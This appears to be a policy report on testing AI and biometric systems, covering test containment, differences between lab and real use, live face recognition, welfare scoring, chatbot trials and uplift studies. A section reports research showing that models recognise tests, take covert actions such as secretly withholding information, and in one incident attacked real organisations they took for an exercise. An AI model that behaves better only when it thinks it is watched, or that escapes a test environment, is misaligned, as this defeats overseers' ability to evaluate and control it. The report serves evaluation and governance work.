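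Even if the Commission wins this argument, its remedies may not fit the problem. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but a prototype has no customers to protect. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would address the cause more directly than a recall.

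The Commission questions developers, who are responsible for their own models. But Irregular supplied the environments in the Anthropic and Google cases, and a British state body ran the test in the AISI case. The AI Act gives the Commission much less direct control over such testers than over developers. A government that hires one should write the containment requirements into the contract and have someone other than the tester try to get out of the environment before any model is tested there.

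## Finding where test conditions differ from real use

Even a well-contained test environment differs from the place where people will use the system. Staff at the benefits office invented the claim files, so the files contain only problems the staff thought of. The paid caseworkers knew that no family would lose its rent money if they made a mistake. Many differences are harmless, but a few can reverse a decision to buy, and the tester has to find those few before anyone relies on the score. No general formula converts a test score into performance in use. Keller and colleagues list the predictive value of pre-deployment tests among CAISI's open research questions.

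### Three kinds of evaluation

People who test biometric systems, which recognise faces, fingerprints or other physical features, have established terms for this problem. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795 distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations. According to NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, each type requires its own protocols and produces different results.

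In a technology evaluation, testers run one component, usually the matching algorithm, on previously collected images. ISO/IEC (2007) intends this method to produce large volumes of comparison scores, which indicate how well an algorithm tells people apart. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers go through the whole system in a simulation of the real setting, so the camera, the signs and the queue all affect the result. In an operational evaluation, testers study the complete system where an agency uses it, with whichever people happen to come through.

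Testers have less control as tests get closer to real use. Vemury (2022), in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, points out that scenario tests can answer questions about race and skin tone that operational tests cannot. A volunteer can fill in a form about ethnicity, but an airport has no such form for each passenger. Misses are also hard to count in real use. If a camera fails to recognise a wanted man in a crowd, nobody in the control room knows he was there, so testers can count misses only if they send known people past the camera. These problems help explain why researchers had studied real-world performance much less extensively than laboratory performance, as GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024).

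Armed forces distinguish developmental from operational testing by purpose and by who does the testing. In developmental testing, the programme's engineers and the contractor check whether a weapon or vehicle meets its specification, and fix what fails. In operational testing, typical troops use it in realistic combat conditions, and an independent team judges whether it is effective and suitable for them. US law generally bars the contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests of major programmes, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A radio might pass every developmental test with its designer at the controls, then fail when a tired corporal uses it wearing gloves. AI vendors often have their own engineers write the prompts when demonstrating products, which makes the demonstration a developmental test even if it takes place in the customer's office.

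### What a laboratory score leaves out

The US Department of Homeland Security runs scenario tests of face recognition at the mock checkpoint in Maryland. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights Implications of FRT* (2024) describes the department as the only agency known to test the technology this way. The department's results show that a good algorithm does not guarantee good performance. In 2019, 12 of 97 combinations of capture devices and matching algorithms for faces, irises and fingerprints met the department's goals, Defense Daily reported.

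In the 2022 tests, volunteers walked through in small groups, and the equipment had to identify them without help from staff. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that matching was nearly flawless, but the best complete system identified 97.4% of people. In 36 of the 40 combinations, most errors occurred while the equipment was capturing the image. A technology evaluation starts with stored photographs that were captured successfully, so it would have missed most of these errors.

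If a camera gets a usable picture of 95% of travellers and the algorithm matches 99.5% of those pictures, the checkpoint recognises about 94.5% of travellers. A perfect algorithm would add only about half a percentage point, while better lighting might add three.

The camera can also cause unequal treatment. Some of the 2022 systems performed worse for certain groups because they had trouble getting good photographs of people with varying skin tones, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023). An agency that responded by replacing the algorithm could easily spend money without fixing the camera problem.

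Later tests gave different results for two airport systems. The department tested the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) identity checks on more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that face capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time, and that matching succeeded for 98% of Black volunteers, the lowest figure for any group. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* describes a prototype touchless system for the TSA's PreCheck lanes. Its matching worked well, but the rate at which it found a face in the photograph varied between 88% and 97%. One of the department's tests could detect only differences of 5% or more between groups, so it could have missed a gap of three or four points.

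Scenario tests also differ from real use. The volunteers have agreed to take part, and they don't face the pressures that real travelers can, such as being late for a flight while looking after a crying child.

### Listing the differences

A tester can start by following one real case from the first input to the final consequence and listing what the test used instead at each step. For the benefits tool, the case might begin with a claimant's phone photo of a letter and end with a caseworker stopping a payment. A caseworker, a vendor engineer and a claimant should then add to the list, because each sees a different part of the process. For camera systems, ISO/IEC (2021) has an annex on factors that influence biometric performance.

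For each difference, the tester should record which way it probably biases the result and roughly how much. Ideally, the tester should do this before seeing the score, because people easily find excuses for a result they dislike.

| Difference | How to detect it | Usual effect on the test result |
|---|---|---|
| People and inputs | Compare test cases with a random sample of recent real ones | Too good if testers removed poor inputs |
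| Users | Compare the system alone with ordinary people using it | Too good, unless users catch the system's errors |
| Surrounding equipment and staff | Count failures at each stage, from capture to final action | Too good if equipment fails, too bad if staff correct mistakes |
| Thresholds | Read the settings on the live system and recalculate | A stricter test setting hides false alarms, a looser one hides misses |
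| Opponents | Pay skilled people to defeat the system | Too good for a system that has to stop them |
| Changes over time | Rerun a fixed set of cases and compare versions | Usually too good |
| Recognition of the test | Remove or add signs of a test and compare behaviour | Usually too good on safety |

Testers can partly automate the comparison of inputs. A tester mixes 500 test cases with 500 recent real ones, trains a simple program to tell them apart, then tries it on cases it has not seen. If the program is right about half the time, the two sets are similar in the features it can detect. If it is right 90% of the time, the tester can examine the features it relied on to see how the sets differ. Some differences will be harmless, such as a different font. An outside body without permission to see real cases can give the program to the agency to run and ask for a summary of the results.

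Measuring how well people perform with and without the system shows what users and staff contribute. Human review is often weaker than people expect. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. Sixty untrained reviewers averaged 66% accuracy on pairs with realistic variation in pose and lighting, and 31 others had a median accuracy of 68% on pairs that researchers had selected for difficulty. Trained officers may do better, but an agency should test its own reviewers before assuming that they will catch the software's mistakes.

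Even a good operational evaluation can leave out opponents. ISO/IEC (2012), the part of the standard on operational testing, explicitly does not address vulnerability testing. Vemury's examples of attacks on face recognition include face swapping and morphing, which might never occur in a month of ordinary use. Leaving defenders out of a test of a model's hacking ability instead overstates the risk, because it makes the attacker look more capable.

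Test conditions can differ from real use because products and the settings they are used in change over time. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains but masks and equality* reports that the systems correctly identified people without masks 95% of the time on average, and people with masks 86% of the time. An airport could not have used a 2019 score to predict how a system would perform when travelers began wearing masks in spring 2020. The version tested also has to match the version in use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that when the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the UK's national police database, the database still used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times. Results for the latest version would have been of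 little use in judging the database.

### Live cameras in London and Cardiff

The NPL's first study for the police came close to an operational evaluation. In July and August 2022, its staff sent 405 recruits, mostly from agencies that supply film extras, into the crowd at five real deployments of live face recognition. Staff scanned a barcode on each recruit's badge after every walk past the cameras, so they knew whom the system should have recognised. The laboratory later replayed the video through the police's NEC software (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The watchlist held the recruits' photographs and about 178,000 police custody photographs.

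At the default threshold, the software recognised recruits on 89% of about 4,000 walks. In a separate run without the recruits on the watchlist, it wrongly matched them on 0.30% of walks. That watchlist was far larger than any the police had used, which gave the testers enough false matches to study. A smaller watchlist gives fewer chances of a false match, so Mansfield divided the rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000, getting about 1 false alert per 6,000 people. The correction is reasonable, but the estimate is imprecise because the 12 false matches came from only seven recruits.

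Mansfield lists six differences from normal use, including the larger watchlist, the lack of an operator to check matches, and compressed video, which may have lowered accuracy. Other test conditions probably inflated the detection rate. The recruits' watchlist photographs were at most a couple of days old, while a wanted person's may be years old. The testers also asked recruits not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

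Crowding on the street lowered the detection rate from 91%, when 70 or fewer people a minute were walking towards the camera, to 85% when it was busier. On the busiest day, the rate was 91% for people taller than 170 cm but 77% for shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them. Most of the recruits under 20 were police cadets who came that day, so the study can't fully separate the effect of age from the effects of height and crowding.

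Equipment failures also affected the results. In Cardiff, the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras malfunctioned. The replacement produced smaller, less frontal images of faces, and the detection rate fell sharply until the laboratory changed the software settings and ran the video again. Cardiff's final score of 94% therefore reflects changes the laboratory made after the event, when anyone the camera missed on the day would already have walked on.

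The testers also relaxed the settings for finding faces in the London videos, which helped raise the overall detection rate from 85% to 89%. They tuned the settings and measured the result on the same footage, so a new deployment may not get the full benefit.

The study's conclusion about fairness needs the same caution. The software recognised Black women on 83% of walks and everyone else on 90%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it counts as equitable under the laboratory's criteria. But the margin of error implied by Mansfield's figures is about seven points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 14 points. A smaller study would have a wider margin of error, making the same difference even more likely to count as equitable.

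### From error rates to wrong alerts

Small changes in error rates can make a large difference to the officers who respond to alerts. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. In the test, the system gave 1 false alert per 10,000 people and detected 80% of those on the list. At those rates, it should produce 8 correct alerts and about 5 false ones, so about 62% of alerts would be correct.

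In the street, the light is worse and the watchlist photographs are older. The system now gives 1 false alert per 2,000 people and detects 60% of those on the list. The officers get 6 correct alerts and about 25 false ones, so only about 19% of the alerts are correct.

In general, if *N* people pass, *w* of them are on the watchlist, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alert rate, the share of alerts that are right is *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*N* − *w*)). In this example, the share falls mostly because *f* rises, which has a large effect because almost everyone who passes is not on the watchlist. If only the detection rate had fallen, 6 of 11 alerts would be right, compared with 8 of 33 if only the false alert rate had risen.

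The number of wanted people matters just as much, and no laboratory can provide it. With 2 on the watchlist instead of 10, only about a quarter of alerts would be correct, even at the test's error rates.

British police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). If a system exactly at that limit, with 80% detection, scanned 50,000 people, 10 of them on the watchlist, it would give about 8 correct alerts and 50 false ones. An agency should therefore ask testers for the expected number of false alerts per day at its own sites, as well as the false alert rate.

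That number takes a lot of data to estimate. Even if 30,000 people who are not on the watchlist pass without a false alert, the tester can be only about 95% confident that the false alert rate is below 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the passes are independent, so it doesn't apply to repeated walks by the same 400 people.

### The national database search

British police also search for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the search software, carried out for the Home Office. For this technology evaluation, the laboratory reused the recruits' photographs from 2022 and searched for them among about 180,000 others.

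When the right person was in the test database, the software put that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That result is for a system with no minimum similarity score, which always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database. The next table shows the results, as percentages of searches, when the software returned only candidates above a minimum score. The last three columns cover searches for people who were not in the database.

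| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 8.4 |

Without knowing the threshold that police actually use, the public would learn little from a supporter of the software who quoted the top row or a critic who quoted the bottom one. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had a measure against the bias reversed after complaining that searches produced fewer potential suspects. Testers have to cover the settings that staff will choose under pressure to produce leads, and should check the setting again after a few months.

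The test photographs probably made the software look better than it is in real use. The NPL's photographers took another picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* notes that police get many of their search images from CCTV or crime scenes. Poor images are likely to reduce the detection rate. They can also shift the similarity scores of both right and wrong matches, so a threshold that works on clear photographs may be wrong for CCTV images.

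The size of the database biases the results in the same direction. The test produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.90 in 3,914 searches, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.08%. The real database is roughly 100 times larger. If false matches increase in proportion, as Mansfield assumed for small rates, the rate in real searches could be as high as 8%. This is only a rough upper limit, but finding no false matches among 180,000 photographs clearly does not guarantee the same result among 19 million.

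The mix of people in a test affects how biased the software appears. The test database held equal numbers of photographs from each group, and the searches were spread fairly evenly across groups. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9%, which is still high compared with their share of those arrests, about 1%. The reweighting did not change the makeup of the database, so the share in real use may differ again.

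Trained officers review the candidates before anyone acts on them, but the laboratory didn't test that step. Good reviewers would remove many false matches. But if the officers are no better than the untrained people in the matching experiments, quite a few innocent people could remain on the list of suspects.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam checked its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias and corrected it, but still got unexpected results when it used the model. Smart Check scored benefit applications so that staff could decide which ones to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

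The developers trained Smart Check on the results of past investigations and did not give it applicants' nationality or gender. Even so, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants in development tests. The team then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap narrowed.

In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also chose cases no better than the existing process, and the city abandoned it.

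The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the people and inputs differed. Past investigations cover people whom staff once considered suspicious, while the pilot covered everyone who applied over a few months. A correction that balances errors in the first group may not balance them in the second. Nobody has proved that this difference caused the reversal, and chance may have contributed. If a model flags one application in ten, a pilot of 1,600 applications yields 160 flags, and dividing those by nationality, gender and outcome leaves groups small enough for chance to affect the results.

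The city could have found some of this earlier by training the model on older cases and testing it on the most recent ones. A random split of past cases hides changes over time, because both parts come from the same years. Investigating a random sample of applications would also have helped, because the records otherwise show only the errors that staff looked for. But investigations are intrusive, so a city needs a good reason to impose them on people it doesn't suspect.

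### Medical advice from chatbots

With Smart Check, the people differed between testing and real use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a trial by Oxford researchers in which the cases stayed the same and only the user changed. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios that doctors had written with agreed answers. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

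Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in less than 44.2%.

The models' medical knowledge was therefore not the main obstacle. Users often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave useful suggestions that users didn't include in their final answers. A health ministry that had tested only the models would have overestimated performance by about 60 percentage points on the first task.

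The researchers also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, played by another language model. The simulated patients did better than the humans, and their results did not predict where the humans would fail. A government that uses simulated users to save money should first compare them with a sample of real users.

The trial also differed from real use. The participants were not ill, and someone with chest pain may describe it in more detail than a person reading about it, or may panic and describe it badly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The 60-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for a current product, but testing with users is needed whatever the gap's exact size.

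### Models that recognise a test

A language model might perform better if it notices that it is being tested. Test prompts often contain clues, such as a company with an odd name or a password left in plain view. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness".

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Models estimated how likely each one was to be a test. For a randomly chosen test and real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and humans found it easier to spot tests of agents than tests of chatbots, which is awkward for governments because many of the serious risks come from agents.

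This experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked. Models sometimes also suspect a test without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the evaluator Apollo Research saw so much of this in early tests that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

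A model's recognition that it is being tested can also change the result. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to follow rules against deceiving its users and developers. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

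Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs that it classifies as real use and 1% of runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the tester will see misbehaviour in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6% of runs. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in real use will be 10%, more than twice what the tester saw.

A tester could try to correct the figure by keeping only the runs in which the model never mentioned a test. This is a useful check, but the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that look artificial may differ from the rest in other ways. A better method is to run the same task with and without the suspicious details. A tester with access to the model's internals can also suppress the activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests.

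A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, if the model recognises the test and behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real. In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, models attacked real organisations partly because they mistook the organisations for part of an exercise. The tester has to measure the direction of the error for each kind of behaviour.

### When an imperfect test is good enough

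Testers often reply that an unrealistic test can still show which system is better or set a limit on how good or bad a system could be. They have a point, since Vemury lists relative performance among the questions that technology evaluations can answer, and a buyer choosing between two products may not need an exact error rate.

A test's ranking of systems carries over to real use if the conditions missing from the test affect all the systems similarly, or if the gap between the systems is much larger than any difference in those effects. The NPL's two live camera tests show how a ranking can change with conditions. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on the same 2022 videos it had used for NEC's, and both systems detected 89% of recruits overall. Corsight detected more than NEC on the Piccadilly Circus video (93% against 89%) but fewer on the Oxford Street video from 7 July (84% against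 90%). Some of this may be chance, and the two systems used different settings, but a buyer who had tested on only one of those days could have chosen either system, depending on the day.

The Oxford trial is a more serious warning, since neither the models' own scores nor the simulated patients predicted what happened when real people used the models. A tester can check a ranking with little extra work by making the test harder in several ways, such as using older photographs, busier streets or less careful users. If the same system stays ahead each time, the ranking is probably reliable. If the order changes, the agency needs to know which conditions are most common at its own sites.

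A test result sets an upper or lower limit on performance in real use only if all the important differences between the test and real use push the result in the same direction. The national database test used clear, recent photographs and a small database, both of which probably made the software look better. Its detection rates are therefore best read as an upper limit for searches with poor images. In the live camera study, some differences made the software look better and others made it look worse, so its 89% result is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

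Even a valid limit may be too loose to help. A police chief who knows that a system detects at most 99% of suspects still doesn't know whether it will detect 90% or 40%. The limit is most useful when the system does badly in the test. If a benefits tool misses a third of the important documents in clean, typed files, the office can reject it without testing bad scans, provided staff wouldn't catch the omissions. If the tool misses 1%, it is worth testing on the scans.

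## Testing in the field and deciding on the results

If the benefits tool handles bad scans as well as clean files, the office has good reason to try it on live claims. But a mistake could now leave someone unable to pay their rent, so it makes sense to expand the tool's use gradually. The tool first runs where nobody can act on its output, then a few caseworkers use it, then more offices adopt it. The office keeps measuring the tool's performance for as long as it is in use.

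### A silent run and a limited pilot

In a silent run, or shadow mode, the tool processes live claims while caseworkers decide as usual without seeing its output. A bad recommendation can't hurt a claimant because nobody follows it. The office also learns whether the tool works with its document system and with the full mix of claims that arrive in an ordinary month.

Suppose the tool and the caseworkers disagree on 160 of 2,000 claims. Experienced reviewers can examine all 160 without knowing which answer came from the tool. They should also check some of the 1,840 claims on which the two agree, because the tool and the caseworker may have missed the same document. If 4 of 200 sampled agreements are wrong, about 37 of the 1,840 are probably wrong, and reviewing only the disagreements would miss them all.

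When the tool is right and the caseworker is wrong, the office knows about a mistake that may be costing a claimant money, and it shouldn't wait for the study to end to act. Reviewers should check disagreements within days and correct any harmful decision. This doesn't spoil the comparison if the caseworker's original decision is already on record.

A silent run can't show what caseworkers do with the tool's advice, and the Oxford trial of medical chatbots found that users can greatly affect the results. In a limited pilot, perhaps 20 caseworkers use the tool on real claims for two months while 20 others work without it. The office should assign caseworkers to the two groups at random, because otherwise the keenest staff will volunteer for the tool and make it look better than it is.

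Before the pilot, the office should list the claims it will exclude, such as those where an error could lead to eviction, and the events that will end the pilot early. Somebody outside the project needs the power to stop the pilot, because a manager who has promised the minister a launch date will find reasons to continue. An outside body can fill this role if its contract lets it stop the pilot without asking first.

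Security evaluators can't run a pilot with real attackers. For a frontier model, an uplift study replaces the pilot, and release can begin with a small group of vetted users.

### Safeguards and the EU's rules

Claimants in a pilot need to know that software is involved, how to reach a person who can overrule it, and how to get money back if it causes a wrong decision. EU law requires some of these protections.

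Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. A public authority considering the system can partner with the provider on the test. The provider writes a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, which the market surveillance authority must approve. Where national law allows tacit approval, 30 days without an answer counts as approval. A test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it explains why. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the provider must report serious incidents.

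People in the test generally must give informed consent first. According to *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must be told the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

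Consent means less when someone needs the money. A claimant who is behind on rent may agree to anything that seems likely to speed up the claim, so the office should promise that refusing won't cause delay and then check that it doesn't. Refusals can also bias the result. If people who struggle to read the official language refuse more often, the pilot will contain fewer of the claims that the tool is likely to get wrong. The office can check for this by comparing those who agreed with those who refused, using information it already lawfully holds.

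The provider also has to register the test. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex IX* lists the information the provider must submit and keep up to date, including an identification number for the test and the provider's contact details.

The Digital Omnibus widened these rules, so Article 60 now covers products such as medical devices as well as the uses in Annex III. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests for products under a separate group of EU laws, including cars, trains and aircraft. States that allow these tests must adopt a framework for them, alone or jointly, so a company testing a driving system may face different rules in neighbouring countries.

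A provider can also apply to a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 (the law firm Hannes Snellman publishes the text with the related articles). The provider and a national authority agree on a plan to develop and test an innovative system under supervision for a limited time. The authority advises on the law and writes a report at the end, which the provider can use as evidence of compliance. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others.

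Some sandboxes in other fields have offered only legal advice, without real testing of the product. A buyer that receives a sandbox report should therefore look for measured results on cases like its own.

### Designing an uplift study

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. In 15 of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without the AI system. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, so the paper may miss problems that developers know well.

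NIST announced a draft guide, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft may change after the comment period, so an agency that starts a study this winter should record its own design choices in full instead of treating the draft as a settled standard.

The comparison group determines what the result means. Caseworkers with the new tool will probably do better than caseworkers with nothing, but the office wants to know whether they do better than caseworkers using its current search software. Security studies often use a comparison group that has only the internet. Such a group becomes harder to arrange as search engines and office software add AI features, and an old comparison may no longer reflect the tools people would otherwise use.

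Researchers seldom get the participants they want. One interviewee had studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. For security studies, researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and patience differ from an attacker's. Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. Researchers can measure it beforehand, balance it across groups or train everyone, but training makes the sample less representative of untrained people.

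The model may change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. If an update reaches all participants at once, researchers can still compare the groups, but the result describes a changing product rather than one version. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, the comparison itself may be invalid. The contract should require the developer to keep one version available until the study ends, and the researchers should record which version produced each answer.

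The comparison group can also be exposed to AI if participants share tips over lunch or use a chatbot on their phones. Researchers can lend out restricted laptops, keep the groups apart and offer an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating. Prizes for good performance make the work more realistic, but they also give the comparison group a reason to cheat. In the benefits pilot, it might be safer to assign whole offices to one group or the other. However, people in the same office tend to get similar results, so the pilot would then need more caseworkers.

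Participants usually know whether they have the AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they try. The people who score the work don't need to know, so the researchers should hide from them which participants had the AI.

The studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 20% of people succeed without AI, a median-sized study with 55 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only when AI raises the success rate to about 44%. Having the same chance of detecting a rise to 30% would take about 290 people per group. A small study that finds no effect may have missed one large enough to matter.

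A study also covers only the route to harm that its designers chose. If AI doesn't help people attack a network in one way, it may still help them in another. Paskov and colleagues advise governments to rely on several studies with different designs and to add forecasting or scenario analysis when the technology changes faster than anyone can study it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial large enough to show the value and limits of this method. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

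The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the study's laptops and network blocked AI tools. Everyone received four hours of training in AI before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

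The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes are too few to rule out either a large reduction or a large increase in success with AI.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of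 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after the trial, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study than as a finding.

The trial was too small because the work proved harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result also doesn't measure the effect of any single model, because GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

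Frontier models of the same period outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert-written questions. The models still gave no clear advantage to beginners, who may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

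*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for work done entirely on computers. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so people who learn to use them well might gain more.

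One explanation is that AI helps much more with problems on a screen than with work that requires practised manual skill. But the two studies also used different tasks and measures, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the laboratory setting alone. A government that relied only on the computer study might overestimate what novices could do in practice, while one that relied only on the laboratory trial might underestimate it, since the models are now more than a year old and an attacker may have longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

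### How much a clean record proves

Serious failures are rare in a good system, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose the benefits tool handles 300 live claims in the pilot and reviewers find no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the claims are independent and representative of later ones, the chance of *n* claims without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. For 300 claims, the limit is about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 serious failures in 100,000 uses. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free claims gives nearly the same limit.

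The true failure rate may be far below 1%, but the pilot can't show that. A tool that fails once in 1,000 claims has a 74% chance of processing 300 without a failure, and it would still fail about 100 times in 100,000 claims.

As with false alerts from a police camera, the office needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 200 claims a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months, which is longer than the EU allows for a real-world test without an extension. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

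These figures also assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch 80%, a clean run of 300 supports a limit of about 1.2%.

Testers can sometimes learn more from fewer trials by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose serious failures happen only in claims with handwritten letters, which make up 2% of the total. If the tool handles 600 of these without a failure, the upper limit on the serious failure rate is 0.5% for handwritten claims and 0.01% for all claims. The office would otherwise need 30,000 trials to reach the same overall limit. However, that limit doesn't hold if typed claims can fail too, so the office would have to test a fair number of those to see whether the assumption looks sound.

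It may be easier to make failures less harmful. If claimants get a month to supply a missing document before a payment stops, many of the tool's mistakes will lead to a phone call rather than a missed rent payment.

The office can use the same arithmetic to pace a staged release. After *n* uses without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be about 3 in *n*. If the next stage has as many uses as all the previous ones together, the office should prepare for about three serious failures, or about 30 if it has ten times as many. This is a good reason to double the number of users at each stage instead of going from one office to the whole country.

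A staged release can also serve as an experiment. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, so researchers can learn from the order in which people receive it. If 40 benefits offices get the tool in random order over four months, the offices still waiting form a comparison group at almost no extra cost. This works only while the agency can slow or withdraw the release, and a model's weights can't be recalled once the developer has published them.

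### Monitoring after release

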